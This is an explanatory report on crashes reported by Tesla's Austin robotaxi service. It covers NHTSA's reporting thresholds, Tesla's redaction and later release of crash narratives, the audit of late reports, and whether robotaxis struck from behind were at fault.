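# Crash reports from Tesla's Austin robotaxi service before and after the removal of in-car monitors

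## The Austin service and the federal crash-reporting rule

Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, offers ride-hailing in cars driven by software. It opened on 22 June 2025 with a Tesla employee, called a safety monitor, in every car. On 22 January 2026, Tesla began giving some rides with no employee in the car. By mid-February, it had reported 14 crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026).

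Those reports are the main public evidence of how the cars drove with a monitor on board who could stop them. How useful they are for judging cars without monitors depends partly on NHTSA's reporting rule, which determines which collisions a company must report, how soon, and in what detail.

### The service and the monitor

Tesla kept the launch small. In May 2025, chief executive Elon Musk forecast about ten cars in the first week and probably 1,000 within a few months, according to InsideEVs (2026). Fortune (2025) reported that Musk then said he wanted only around a dozen cars at first, and that the exact number on launch day was unknown. The cars were Model Ys and operated inside a zone in south Austin. Tesla invited the riders, most of them online personalities friendly to the company, and they paid $4.20 a trip. A photograph of Tesla's control room showed 112 rides and 499 miles, about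 4.5 miles a ride. By February 2026, anyone in the city could hail a car through Tesla's app, according to CBS News.

The monitor sat in the front passenger seat, with nobody behind the wheel, and could do little from there except stop the car. Futurism described footage of a robotaxi pulling over to drop off its rider while a UPS truck reversed into the same spot. The monitor tapped a "Stop In Lane" button on the touchscreen before they could collide. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Rollout Is About Looking Good And Little Else* describes a ride in which stopping was not enough, and the monitor had to get out in the middle of the road, take the driver's seat and make a left turn by hand. Monitors could also ask for help from a remote operator, a Tesla employee who drives the car from elsewhere. Two of the crash accounts in Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’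 crashes* (2026) begin with such a request.

On 1 September 2025, Tesla extended the service to highways and moved the monitor to the driver's seat on trips that included highway driving. Tesla called this "a self-imposed cautious first step" in a post quoted by ArenaEV (2025). The words "safety monitor present" in a crash report can therefore refer to someone with a stop button or someone with a steering wheel and brakes, which makes a large difference when judging what the monitors prevented.

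Outsiders cannot say very precisely how fast the fleet grew. Musk announced in November 2025 that it would roughly double the next month, but Malay Mail (2025) noted that its starting size was unclear. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Appears to Have 29 Robotaxis in Operation in Austin* (2025) reported an outside count of 29 in Austin at the start of December. The first official figure came in late May 2026, when new state rules required Tesla to register its vehicles. Tesla had 42 in all of Texas, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). The Next Web's *Tesla has 42 robotaxis in Texas. Waymo has 577* (2026) described these as cars authorized for driverless ride-hailing, so the count may omit any that still ran only with monitors. By 1 September 2026 the state registry listed 314 Tesla vehicles across Texas, 269 Model Ys and 45 of the newer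 Cybercabs, according to the copy in Platform Aeronaut's *Tesla Robotaxi* (2026). No comparable count exists for Austin alone.

### Why the robotaxis count as automated driving

NHTSA did not approve the service before it opened, because it does not approve vehicle systems in advance or certify how well their software drives. It follows up on possible defects once cars are on the road. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *U.S. regulators are circling after Tesla’s Robotaxi launch included unexpected behavior* that the agency contacted Tesla the day after the launch, after riders' videos showed one robotaxi in a lane meant for oncoming traffic and another braking hard for no obvious reason. Such videos reach the agency only by chance, but for crashes it relies on a standing order that requires named companies to report them.

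The order treats Level 2 driver assistance differently from automated driving systems (ADS). Level 2 driver assistance, such as the Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software in privately owned Teslas, steers and controls speed, but a human driver must keep watching the road. An ADS is hardware and software meant to do all the driving within set conditions, which corresponds to Levels 3 to 5 on the scale of the engineering society SAE.

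NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a system capable of the whole driving task as an ADS "regardless of the presence of a safety operator". A prototype also counts as an ADS if the finished product is intended to be one. Having an employee watch the road therefore doesn't change a robotaxi's classification. The Next Web noted that Tesla certified its Texas robotaxis as Level 4 after earlier classifying them as Level 2, but in the Austin crash reports Tesla entered ADS.

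The category matters because NHTSA sets a much lower threshold for ADS crashes:

| What happened in the crash | ADS (robotaxi) | Level 2 (private Tesla) |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, vulnerable road user struck, or air bag deployed | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Vehicle towed away, none of the above | Report within five days | No report |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | Monthly report | No report |
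| Only property damage, $1,000 or less; the car was alone in the crash or struck something | Monthly report | No report |
| Only property damage, $1,000 or less; another vehicle struck the car | No report | No report |

NHTSA explained in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice answering public comments on the order, that an ADS warrants closer oversight because it does all the driving without a driver's involvement. In the same notice, the agency forecasts about 3,704 Level 2 crash reports a year, from a technology already installed in millions of cars, and about 5,425 ADS reports from far smaller fleets. Nearly half of the ADS reports, about 2,615, would be monthly reports, a type that does not exist for Level 2. A large part of the imbalance comes from the lower reporting threshold for ADS crashes, and some comes from better crash detection in ADS fleets.

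### From a contact to a report

The third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025, six days before the Austin launch, so the same reporting criteria apply to every crash in the service. Counts from earlier years used different criteria. The previous version required companies to report all ADS crashes, with no damage threshold, as NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains.

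A company must first establish that a crash occurred. NHTSA defines a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes or allegedly causes any damage, injury or death. The company's car counts as involved even without touching anything if its braking or steering contributed to a collision between others. The crash must also have happened on a publicly accessible road.

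A crash meets the rule's engagement test if the ADS was engaged, or anyone tried to engage it, between 30 seconds before impact and the end of the crash. NHTSA keeps the 30-second window to allow for handovers between the software and a human, and for confusion about which of them is driving. Without it, a company could avoid reporting a crash whenever someone grabbed the wheel a second before impact. In Austin, a crash with a remote operator at the controls is also reportable if the ADS was driving in the 30 seconds before impact.

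The clock starts when the company has notice of the crash, which can come from the car's own data, a news story, a complaint or a lawsuit, and the company need not have verified it. It then has five calendar days if any of these followed:

- a death
- the transport of anyone to a hospital for treatment
- a strike of a vulnerable road user, meaning anyone outside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist
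- the deployment of an air bag
- a tow-away, where the crash involved an ADS car

The reporting deadline is the same whether the passenger who went to hospital was in the robotaxi or the other vehicle. It is also the same regardless of which vehicle was towed.

Less serious crashes go into a monthly report, due on the 15th of the month after the company received notice of the crash. The company must report a crash if the expected damage is more than $1,000. Below that figure, it must still report the crash if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object. A crash on the first of a month can legally go unreported for about six weeks, so counts of recent crashes may be incomplete.

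NHTSA designed the low-damage exception to filter out cases in which somebody else hits a stationary car. Tesla must therefore report a $300 scratch that a robotaxi leaves on a parked car, but not the same scratch left by a driver who nudges a waiting robotaxi. Several Austin reports describe a stopped Tesla struck from behind. If Tesla applied the rule as written, each of those crashes either involved expected damage above $1,000 or met one of the five-day criteria, and lighter bumps may have gone unreported. The Tesla therefore probably did the hitting in a somewhat higher share of reported crashes than of all its contacts.

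A company must update a five-day report by the 15th of the following month if it receives materially new information on certain points, including the severity of injuries, the damage and the narrative, which is the free-text account of the crash. Companies do not have to update monthly reports, and according to NHTSA's public guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, they need not look for further details. An updated report keeps its identification number but gets a new version number, so one crash can fill several rows of the public file, and counting rows overstates the number of crashes. NHTSA adds a "Same Incident ID" so that users can match reports of the same crash.

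A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, and up to $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. In October 2025 the agency opened an audit of Tesla's reporting because, according to *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), the company had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. The audit covered all of Tesla's reporting since 2021 and made no specific finding about Austin, but it is a reason not to assume that the file for any given month is complete.

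### One curb, three drivers

In January 2026 a robotaxi was reversing into an empty parking space in Austin at 2 mph when its right rear tire touched the corner of a curb. It carried a monitor but no passengers. Tesla recorded property damage, no injury and no police investigation in a filing reproduced as Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-13646* (2026).

The scrape counted as a crash under the order because the tire struck property, Tesla recorded damage, and the ADS was engaged. The cost of the damage does not matter, because the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved. The scrape met none of the five-day criteria, so Tesla had to file a monthly report, and the scrape became one of the 14 crashes.

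If a privately owned Tesla hit the same curb while reversing with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) engaged, Tesla would not have to report the crash, even if the car sent it full data on the event. The order does not require a report on a Level 2 crash in which no one is killed or taken to a hospital, no vulnerable road user is involved and no air bag deploys. If the owner were reversing by hand, the order would not apply at all, and NHTSA confirms that individual owners and drivers have no reporting duties under it. Of the three crashes, only the robotaxi's would leave a federal record.

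The robotaxi's scrape still matters, because a car that misjudges a curb while reversing may misjudge other things, and NHTSA wants to hear about such faults early. But the total of 14 crashes includes incidents that most drivers wouldn't call crashes, along with collisions that anyone would.

### What the order does not collect

Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, and the agency publishes crash counts without adjusting for either. Its public guide urges caution in comparing companies, because one with more crashes may just have more cars on the road for many more miles. The guide adds that companies operate in different places, and that some learn of a crash at once from the car's data while others wait for a customer to complain. This last difference matters most for privately owned cars with Level 2 systems. Robotaxi operators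 generally have detailed data from every car, so the missing mileage is a bigger obstacle to comparing them.

Several commenters asked NHTSA to collect more data. NHTSA declined in the May 2026 notice, arguing that the order is an early-warning mechanism, not a program for "apples-to-apples" scorecards, and that the agency can demand mileage from a company in a follow-up investigation. That is a reasonable position for an agency looking for defects, but it means the public has to get mileage figures from other sources.

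NHTSA also declined to require reports of near-misses because they would add to the burden on companies. This may be the most serious gap for the Austin service, since federal records don't show how often monitors prevented collisions. When the monitor stopped the robotaxi short of the UPS truck, there was no impact and so nothing to report. Yet that event is better evidence of whether the car could manage alone than a dozen rear-end bumps at red lights.

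It can be hard to tell from a report's coded fields, its fixed-choice entries, whether a monitor was aboard. Tesla entered "None" under driver or operator type for the curb scrape, although its narrative places a monitor in the car. The entry is defensible because NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), a data dictionary that predates the third amendment, defines "None" to mean that no individual was responsible for any part of the driving. But the same code would also fit an empty car. The date doesn't resolve the question for a January crash, because NHTSA publishes only the month and year of each crash and Tesla's first driverless rides came on January 22. Readers would need the narrative for a crash that month, but it is one of three fields that a company may ask NHTSA to withhold as confidential business information.

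## What Tesla published, what it redacted and when that changed

Until the spring of 2026, Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold the narrative of every robotaxi crash it reported. The coded fields stayed public, but each narrative was replaced with the same notice that the text might contain confidential business information.

### The 14 crashes in the February file

The table below shows what the public could see on 17 February 2026. It follows the list in Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ adds 5 more crashes in Austin in a month*, compiled from NHTSA's file. Electrek printed few report numbers. The July numbers come from Electrek's *Tesla is trying to hide 3 Robotaxi accidents*, and the January number is for the curb scrape.

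| Report number | Month | Speed | Other party or object | Tesla's movement | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13781-11375 | Jul 2025 | 2 mph | SUV | Right turn | Minor injury, hospital |
| 13781-11507 | Jul 2025 | 0 mph | SUV | Stopped | Property damage |
| 13781-11459 | Jul 2025 | 8 mph | Fixed object | Other | Minor injury, no hospital |
| – | Sep 2025 | 6 mph | Fixed object | Left turn | Property damage |
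| – | Sep 2025 | 6 mph | Passenger car | Straight | Property damage |
| – | Sep 2025 | 0 mph | Cyclist | Stopped | Property damage |
| – | Sep 2025 | 27 mph | Animal | Stopped | No injury reported |
| – | Oct 2025 | 18 mph | Other | Straight | Property damage |
| – | Nov 2025 | 0 mph | Other | Stopped | No injury reported |
| – | Dec 2025 | 17 mph | Fixed object | Straight | Property damage |
| – | Jan 2026 | 4 mph | Heavy truck | Straight | Property damage |
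| – | Jan 2026 | 0 mph | Bus | Stopped | Property damage |
| 13781-13646 | Jan 2026 | 2 mph | Fixed object | Backing | Property damage |
| – | Jan 2026 | 1 mph | Pole or tree | Backing | Property damage |

The speeds show that the Tesla was stationary in four of these crashes. In the two backing crashes and the three with a "fixed object" in front of or beside the car, the Tesla evidently touched something that could not move. For the rest, the codes do not show who hit whom. Two rows list the object only as "Other". The row for the animal crash lists the car as stopped but gives its speed as 27 mph, so either Tesla chose the wrong code or Electrek copied it wrongly.

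News outlets disagreed about one of the two injuries. CBS News dated them to July and October. Bloomberg's story, reprinted as Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026), put both in July, as did Electrek. July is almost certainly right. Electrek had already listed both of these reports when the service was about two months old, before October began, and the only October crash in the file has property damage as its severity. (The hospital case was then still on file as property damage; Tesla revised it in December.)

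NHTSA's release log, which it kept until June 2025, shows that each monthly file covered reports received up to about a month before publication. If that lag still applied, the February file stopped in mid-January, which fits Electrek's remark that the four January crashes happened in the first half of the month. All 14 crashes would then predate the first driverless rides on 22 January. Bloomberg wrote at the time that it was not immediately clear whether any of the reported crashes involved a car without a monitor.

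The lag probably also explains why the 14 crashes do not include one from January, in which a remote operator drove a robotaxi into a construction barricade. At least 15 crashes had therefore happened by the time news outlets were reporting 14.

### How a narrative becomes confidential

NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for three fields of a crash report:

- the name of the driving system's version
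- whether the car was within its operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is supposed to work
- the narrative

The agency decided in advance that nothing else on the form could qualify as confidential, because police forces and public crash databases already make the same kind of information widely available. That decision made the table above possible.

To claim confidentiality, a company ticks a box beside each field it wants to protect. For the version and the design domain, the form automatically hides the whole answer. For the narrative, the company must also type brackets around the words it considers confidential, and the public version of the report omits only those words. If it ticks the box but types no brackets, the claim is invalid and NHTSA may publish the whole narrative. The agency stresses that requests should be "narrowly tailored" to the information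 that the law can protect.

The company must also email NHTSA's chief counsel a separate request containing a letter supporting the claim, a certificate, a complete copy of the report and a redacted copy for the public. One request can cover every report filed at the same time. Once the company has filed properly, the law forbids NHTSA to disclose the text until the chief counsel rules on the claim.

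This arrangement favors the company until NHTSA rules, and the order sets no deadline for a ruling. A redaction notice in the public file shows only that a company has claimed confidentiality. NHTSA explains in its data dictionary that the same notice in the version fields does not mean the agency has ruled on the claim. The blank narratives were therefore not evidence that NHTSA agreed with Tesla's confidentiality claims about the Austin crashes.

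Tesla used the procedure as broadly as it could, hiding the entire account of the curb scrape and all 13 others. With a narrower claim, it might have hidden only a technical detail or two of the scrape and disclosed the reversing car, the empty parking space and the curb. It is hard to call this a clear breach of the order, because a company can bracket every word if it considers every word sensitive. But it is also hard to see why a city bus scraping a robotaxi at a red light would be commercially sensitive.

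No other operator of automated cars redacted its crash narratives. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed readable ones, as did Zoox, Aurora and Nuro, according to Electrek. Its later article on the released narratives added Avride and May Mobility to the list and described the other operators' accounts as detailed and several paragraphs long. Waymo had reported about 50 crashes in Austin by February, so people comparing the two services there could read accounts of Waymo's crashes but not of Tesla's.

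### The "financial harm" argument

Tesla's argument that it would suffer financial harm if its crash data became public, often mentioned in articles about the robotaxi redactions, was about crashes involving Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, its Level 2 systems. The Washington Post had sued NHTSA for details of those crashes under the Freedom of Information Act, the law on public access to federal records, in a case that Law360 lists as filed in May 2024. In June 2025, before the first robotaxi crash, Tesla asked the judge to block the release, as Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public* reported from a Reuters story.

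Electrek's *Tesla admits it would ‘suffer financial harm’* reports Tesla's argument in the filing that releasing the data would hurt the company financially. Tesla was mainly worried about disclosing hardware and software versions, which it argued competitors could use to count the crashes under each version, judge how well each one worked and measure how fast Tesla was improving. Eddie Gates, a Tesla director responsible for reliability in the field, added in a declaration that rivals could learn how the company detects and investigates crashes, what data it collects from cars, and where its features are strong or weak.

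The newspaper's lawyers replied that the versions could hardly be secret when drivers can look them up in their own cars. That is a good argument about a single car, but a weaker one against Tesla's actual concern. Tesla was worried about a list linking versions to crashes across the whole fleet, which no driver can compile from a dashboard.

A version of the argument does apply to the robotaxis. Tesla learns something from each crash about where its software fails, and it pays for that knowledge by running the cars, recording the data and investigating the crashes. A competitor who could read every account in order would see which mistakes had stopped and which kept happening, without having to run its own cars. In several of the Austin narratives, the car touches something narrow or low at the edge of its path, such as a chain, a trailer hitch or the corner of a curb. A rival engineer might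 well draw conclusions from these about how accurately Tesla's cameras judge clearance.

Tesla also mostly won in court. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reported on 6 April that a federal judge had found the version data and crash narratives confidential because disclosing them would cause competitive harm. NHTSA, which tells companies to keep their confidentiality claims narrow, had joined Tesla in asking for judgment in favor of withholding. The judge could not conclude that NHTSA had shown any harm from releasing the design-domain entries, so the agency lost on that field. The case concerned Level 2 records, but a court that protected those narratives would probably have been receptive to the same claim about robotaxis.

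Still, the claim looks weaker for the robotaxis than for private cars. Version-by-version comparison was central to Tesla's filing, but the accounts, as Electrek later summarized them, include no software versions. Waymo has a much larger driverless service to protect and evidently considers the risk of publishing narratives acceptable.

In November 2025, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its answers to the audit of late crash reports secret. Its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) repeated that rivals would gain an unfair advantage, then added that "nefarious actors" could use the material to "smear Tesla's brand for the sake of notoriety". Embarrassment can hurt a company selling rides in driverless cars, and the wish to avoid it may explain the robotaxi redactions better than trade secrets do. But it is a much weaker reason than trade secrets for withholding crash accounts from the people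 who share the road with those cars.

Consumer Reports (2026) took up that point on 4 May, in a comment on NHTSA's plan to extend the reporting order for three years. It accepted that technical specifications and other trade secrets may deserve protection, but argued that the details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever, be considered confidential", because researchers and the public need the narrative to understand how the crash happened. Consumer Reports objected to the rule, and did not name Tesla or dispute that disclosure could hurt a company. NHTSA could meet the objection by taking the narrative off the list of fields that companies may claim as confidential, or by rejecting claims that cover an entire narrative.

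Consumer Reports also cited its own survey of 2,228 adults, in which 89% wanted companies to report self-driving collisions to regulators, which Tesla was already doing. The survey shows support for the reporting order, but not how many people want the narratives published.

### The release of May 2026

The narratives appeared in NHTSA's data in May 2026. Electrek found that Tesla had filed new versions of all its older robotaxi reports and removed the confidentiality mark. By then there were 17 crashes, all in cars with a monitor aboard: the 14 from February, the January barricade crash and two from March.

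Neither Electrek's coverage nor Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* includes a reason from Tesla for the change, and no other public explanation has emerged. The timing doesn't explain it either. A court had just accepted Tesla's argument for keeping narratives secret, so Tesla gave up a claim it had a good chance of winning. Consumer Reports' comment probably didn't prompt the change. If NHTSA's files still ran about a month behind, Tesla had refiled its reports by mid-April, before the comment was made.

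Tesla may have concluded that publishing the accounts would do it more good than harm, though there is no direct evidence for this. Many of the accounts describe other people driving into a stationary robotaxi. Electrek, which had criticized the redactions for months, acknowledged that the software was not at fault in most of the crashes and argued that Tesla would have had better press if it had published the accounts from the start.

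The narratives changed the meaning of some coded entries. In the July crash at 8 mph, a remote operator had taken over and driven the car into a metal fence. The file recorded a collision with a fixed object while the automated system was engaged, so a reader would naturally have blamed the software. The form has a code for a remote operator, but Tesla did not use it until a crash in Houston that Electrek (2026) reported in July, the first such entry in 22 reports.

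The description of the January crash as "Heavy truck, 4 mph, straight" was misleading in Tesla's favor. It suggests that two vehicles met in traffic and leaves open who was to blame. According to the narrative, the truck was parked, and the robotaxi hit it with a side mirror while squeezing past.

Both corrections rest on Tesla's own descriptions of its crashes. NHTSA publishes what companies submit and warns that early reports may be incomplete, so an unredacted narrative is the company's account, not an investigator's finding. It is still far more useful than a redacted one, because a witness, a passenger or the other driver can contradict it.

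Tesla seems to have kept to the new practice for its robotaxis. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a readable account from a September 2026 report about a pothole in Dallas. Tesla did not extend the practice to everything else it sends NHTSA. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in which Teslas with driver assistance engaged had been stationary in live traffic lanes, for reasons Tesla redacted. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that NHTSA asked Tesla 21 questions in November about the Cybercab, its purpose-built robotaxi, and that the public copy of the answers contained no information.

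### The audit of late reports

The late reports that prompted NHTSA's audit, AQ25002, concern Tesla's Level 2 systems, not the Austin robotaxis. In its letter of 10 October 2025, NHTSA listed more than 120 reports that might have been late, the highest-numbered of which is 13781-11020. The robotaxi reports start at 13781-11375, and Electrek noted that Tesla had reported no automated-driving crashes before the Austin service.

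NHTSA addressed the letter to Eddie Gates, whose declaration Tesla had used in the Washington Post case. It asked when Tesla first learned of each crash and why the report took so long. The agency understood that some of Tesla's data sources had not flagged crashes as they were meant to, and that the company was working through a backlog. Early information also pointed to communication faults in some cars. NHTSA asked for a history of system outages since August 2021, and why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people and was described in a news article.

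Tesla is not the only company to report Level 2 crashes late. Consumer Reports noted that Ford learned of a fatal crash involving its BlueCruise system from a social media post two weeks after the crash.

The audit covers the robotaxis indirectly, because NHTSA also asked how Tesla finds and checks reportable crashes in general, up to the date of the letter. That question also applies to one of the 14 Austin reports, about an October crash in which a car with a monitor aboard hit something at 18 mph. Tesla first reported the crash in December, according to Electrek's list. If the company knew about it in October, the report was due by 15 November. Tesla therefore either filed late or did not learn of the crash until November or later.

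Tesla's answers to the audit were due on 21 November 2025. That day, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts confidential "in perpetuity".

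## Crashes in which another road user hit the Tesla

According to Tesla, another road user hit the robotaxi in six of the 14 crashes. The robotaxi was stopped at a red light in four of them, and moving at 2 mph and 6 mph in the other two.

Those speeds describe only the Tesla. NHTSA's data dictionary, which predates the current form, has a field for the speed of the reporting company's car but none for the other vehicle's, so a crash listed at "0 mph" could be a nudge or a heavy impact. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) gives an average speed of 5.9 mph for the 17 crashes released in May and describes most as happening at very low speeds. Those speeds don't measure the force of a crash in which an SUV hit a robotaxi, though they are a reasonable guide when the robotaxi hit a curb.

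### Four crashes at red lights

The simplest of the six is the second July crash, report 11507. The coded fields recorded a stopped Tesla, an SUV and property damage, which suggested that the SUV hit the Tesla. The narrative, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-11507*, confirms this. The SUV had stopped behind the robotaxi at a red light and then crept forward into it, so sudden braking by the Tesla can't explain the crash. Tesla entered "Unknown" for whether the SUV needed a tow or its air bags deployed. The company may have had little contact with the SUV's driver. If so, the lack of a reported injury is only weak evidence that no one in the SUV was hurt.

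In report 11786, from September, a pedicab (a pedal-powered taxi) came up from behind in the bike lane and hit the robotaxi's right mirror as it passed, according to Alvarez's summary of the narrative. The crash had looked worse in the February file because the coded fields listed a cyclist, and cyclists are usually hurt in collisions with cars. The published account omits how close the Tesla was to the bike lane. The Tesla was partly responsible if its mirror hung over the bike lane, but if the car was in the middle of its own lane, the pedicab's rider misjudged the gap.

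For the November crash, report 13237, Tesla chose the code "Other, see Narrative", but readers could not see the narrative. The text in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-13237* describes a person on a motor scooter who rode into the gap behind the stopped robotaxi, steered right and touched its rear end. The rider then hopped the curb and continued along the sidewalk. Alvarez describes the rider as "fleeing", but Tesla does not, and the rider may have been heading for the sidewalk all along.

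Tesla may not have needed to report the scooter contact. The report's severity entry lists neither injury nor property damage, and a contact that causes neither is arguably not a crash under NHTSA's order. But Tesla seems to have erred on the side of reporting. It labeled the rider a vulnerable road user and filed in the month of the crash, which fits the five-day rule for such cases.

The January 2026 bus crash, report 13648, also appeared in the file as a stopped Tesla with property damage. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-13648* describes the robotaxi waiting in the leftmost lane with two passengers aboard and construction barriers closing the lane to its right. A city bus came from the cross street on the left and turned right into the lane beside the Tesla, and the bus's front bicycle rack scraped the car's left side. The narrative doesn't specify whether the robotaxi had stopped behind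 the line or over it, which matters because a long vehicle needs room to make that turn. Tesla named the Austin Police Department as the investigating agency, so the police may have a separate record of the crash.

### The car reversing the wrong way

The codes for report 11784, from September 2025, were the most misleading of the six. They described a Tesla going straight at 6 mph in a collision with a passenger car at an intersection. A reader would naturally have assumed the robotaxi had driven into someone.

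The narrative in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-11784* describes a crash in a parking lot. A car came into view reversing out of an aisle on the right, against the markings, toward the robotaxi. The Tesla slowed and steered left, but the other car kept reversing and hit the Tesla's right side.

This is the only one of the six crashes in which Tesla describes the software responding to the other vehicle. Slowing while steering away was sensible, but an attentive human driver might have done better by stopping and sounding the horn. Tesla mentions neither, and it doesn't give the distance between the cars when the reversing one appeared, which determines how much anyone could have done.

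Tesla also marked its own car as towed from the scene, which seems inconsistent with a light bump in a parking lot. The narrative doesn't mention a tow. Tesla corrected mistaken tow entries in two other early reports, so this may be an error it missed. If the Tesla was towed, the other car reversed into it harder than the report suggests.

### The revised injury report

Report 11375, on the other crash with an SUV in July 2025, is the only one of the six that records an injury. Tesla filed it in August as property damage only. In December, its third version raised the severity to a minor injury with hospitalization. Electrek noticed the change in February. The details public at that point were an SUV, a right turn, a speed of 2 mph and a hospitalization, which together suggested that a turning Tesla had hit an SUV and hurt someone inside it.

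The narrative contradicted that impression. The robotaxi was in a slip lane, a separate lane for right turns, with a yield sign at the end. It stopped for cross traffic, then crept forward at up to 2 mph while still yielding, and an SUV hit it from behind. There were no passengers. The injured person was the safety monitor, who later reported minor pain and sought medical evaluation.

In February, Electrek took the new code to mean that someone had "required hospital treatment". The narrative supports a weaker claim, since an evaluation may not lead to treatment, and neither implies an overnight stay. The code doesn't settle the matter, because NHTSA's dictionary defines the severity field as the highest level that anyone confirms or alleges. The revision shows that the original entry was incomplete and that the impact was hard enough for someone in the car to complain of pain. The monitor's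 diagnosis and recovery are unknown, as is the SUV's speed.

It is also unclear whether Tesla revised the report late, because the deadline depended on when it learned of the injury. Electrek called the revision, which came five months after the crash, a "delayed admission". Under NHTSA's order, even verbal information from inside the company counts as notice, so a monitor telling a supervisor about a hospital visit would have given Tesla notice. If that happened in July, Tesla was months late, but if it happened in November, a correction in the first half of December met the deadline for updates.

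The monitor worked for Tesla, so an early conversation was more likely than if the injured person had been a stranger in the SUV. But people sometimes report pain long after a crash, and the form doesn't resolve the question because it records when a company first heard of a crash, not when it heard of an injury. Tesla had also filed a second version before December, and neither Electrek nor the Bloomberg story in Claims Journal explained what it changed.

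The public learned of the hospitalization later than NHTSA did, about seven months after the crash, and learned that the injured person was a Tesla employee only after ten. Tesla announced neither, though the order required it to inform only the agency.

### Does being hit mean not being at fault?

Other road users hit the Tesla in eight of the 17 crashes on Electrek's list, including two rear-end crashes in March 2026, and in six of the first 14. Electrek wrote in July 2026 that the narratives had "largely vindicated Tesla on the fault question", saying that most of the crashes were rear-endings and sideswipes by inattentive human drivers, but eight of 17 is just under half. The software apparently did not cause ten of the 17, but that total includes two crashes in which a remote operator was controlling the car.

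Even in the crashes that do fit the description, being struck by another vehicle doesn't mean the Tesla was not at fault. In a rear-end crash, blame usually falls on the following driver, who is supposed to leave enough room to stop. But a car that is never legally at fault can still get hit more often than a well-driven car would if the drivers behind it can't predict what it will do. Insurers care mostly about blame, but anyone judging how well the software drives should also consider how often the car gets hit.

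In its article on the released narratives, Electrek asked whether overcautious driving had contributed to the slip-lane crash. It could have, because a driver waiting second in a slip lane has to watch both the car in front and the cross traffic. When the car in front starts to roll, the second driver may assume it is leaving, look left for a gap and move off, then hit the first car if it has gone only a few feet at walking pace. A car that creeps is harder to predict than one that stays put or commits to the turn. Riders' early videos of sudden braking also gave some reason to suspect that Tesla's software was hesitant.

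Human drivers also creep forward at yield signs, often to get a better view, and other drivers run into them too. The same SUV might have hit a person driving exactly as the Tesla did. Hesitation could explain at most one of the six crashes. In four of the others, the robotaxi was waiting at a red light, where any driver would have been stationary, and in the fifth it was trying to get out of the way of a car going the wrong way.

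Tesla's pattern is also normal for automated cars. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, NHTSA, 2026) analyzes 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in which an automated driving system had been engaged within 30 seconds of impact. Of the 1,437 that involved light vehicles, 31% were rear-end crashes. The automated car was the one struck in 94% of sideswipes between vehicles going the same way and in 95% of backing crashes. Most of the light-vehicle crashes from 2023 onward involved cars with no safety driver, so the pattern is not limited to supervised testing.

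But these figures can't rule out a problem with the software. If automated cars in general drive more hesitantly than people do, they will all get hit more often, and each company's record will look normal beside the others. Only a comparison with human drivers could reveal this. Espeland doesn't make one and stresses that the presentation contains no safety claims. Most of the crashes also date from when companies had to report even the lightest bumps, so Tesla's six in 14 can't be compared directly with those percentages.

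Video and braking data could come close to settling what happened in the slip-lane crash. Front footage would show whether the Tesla passed up a gap that most drivers would have taken, and rear footage would show what the SUV's driver was doing. A record of speed and braking over the last ten seconds or so would show whether the robotaxi rolled forward once or kept starting and stopping. Tesla may well have all of this data. NHTSA's form includes questions about whether video, telematics and event-recorder data exist, but the company does not have to attach them. Testing the broader suspicion about hesitant driving would require comparing how often robotaxis and human drivers are hit from behind per thousand stops at the same junctions.

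Until somebody publishes such data, the case for the robotaxis rests on a few sentences that Tesla wrote about each crash. None of the six accounts, as published, includes the other party's version. The four reproduced in full open with a statement that the update makes no material change to the facts and "only removes confidential or personally identifying information". Electrek took this to mean that Tesla had dropped its confidentiality claim. It could also mean that Tesla cut some words before publication, in which case NHTSA has seen more than the public has. There is no sign that any of the accounts is false, and a stopped car with damage to its rear bumper is hard to misrepresent, but it is easier to leave out details that would count against the Tesla, such as its position in the lane or a false start.

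### What a monitor could have done

A monitor's stop button was no help in the four red-light crashes, because the car had already stopped. Someone in the driver's seat would have had a few more options, such as sounding the horn at the creeping SUV or backing away from the bus if there was space behind. These options probably wouldn't have helped against a scooter or a pedicab coming from behind.

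In the slip lane, a monitor who pressed the stop button would have halted the robotaxi in front of an SUV that was about to move, which might have made the crash more likely. The monitor could have prevented the crash only by keeping the car from creeping, and nobody would think to stop a car rolling at 2 mph toward a yield sign.

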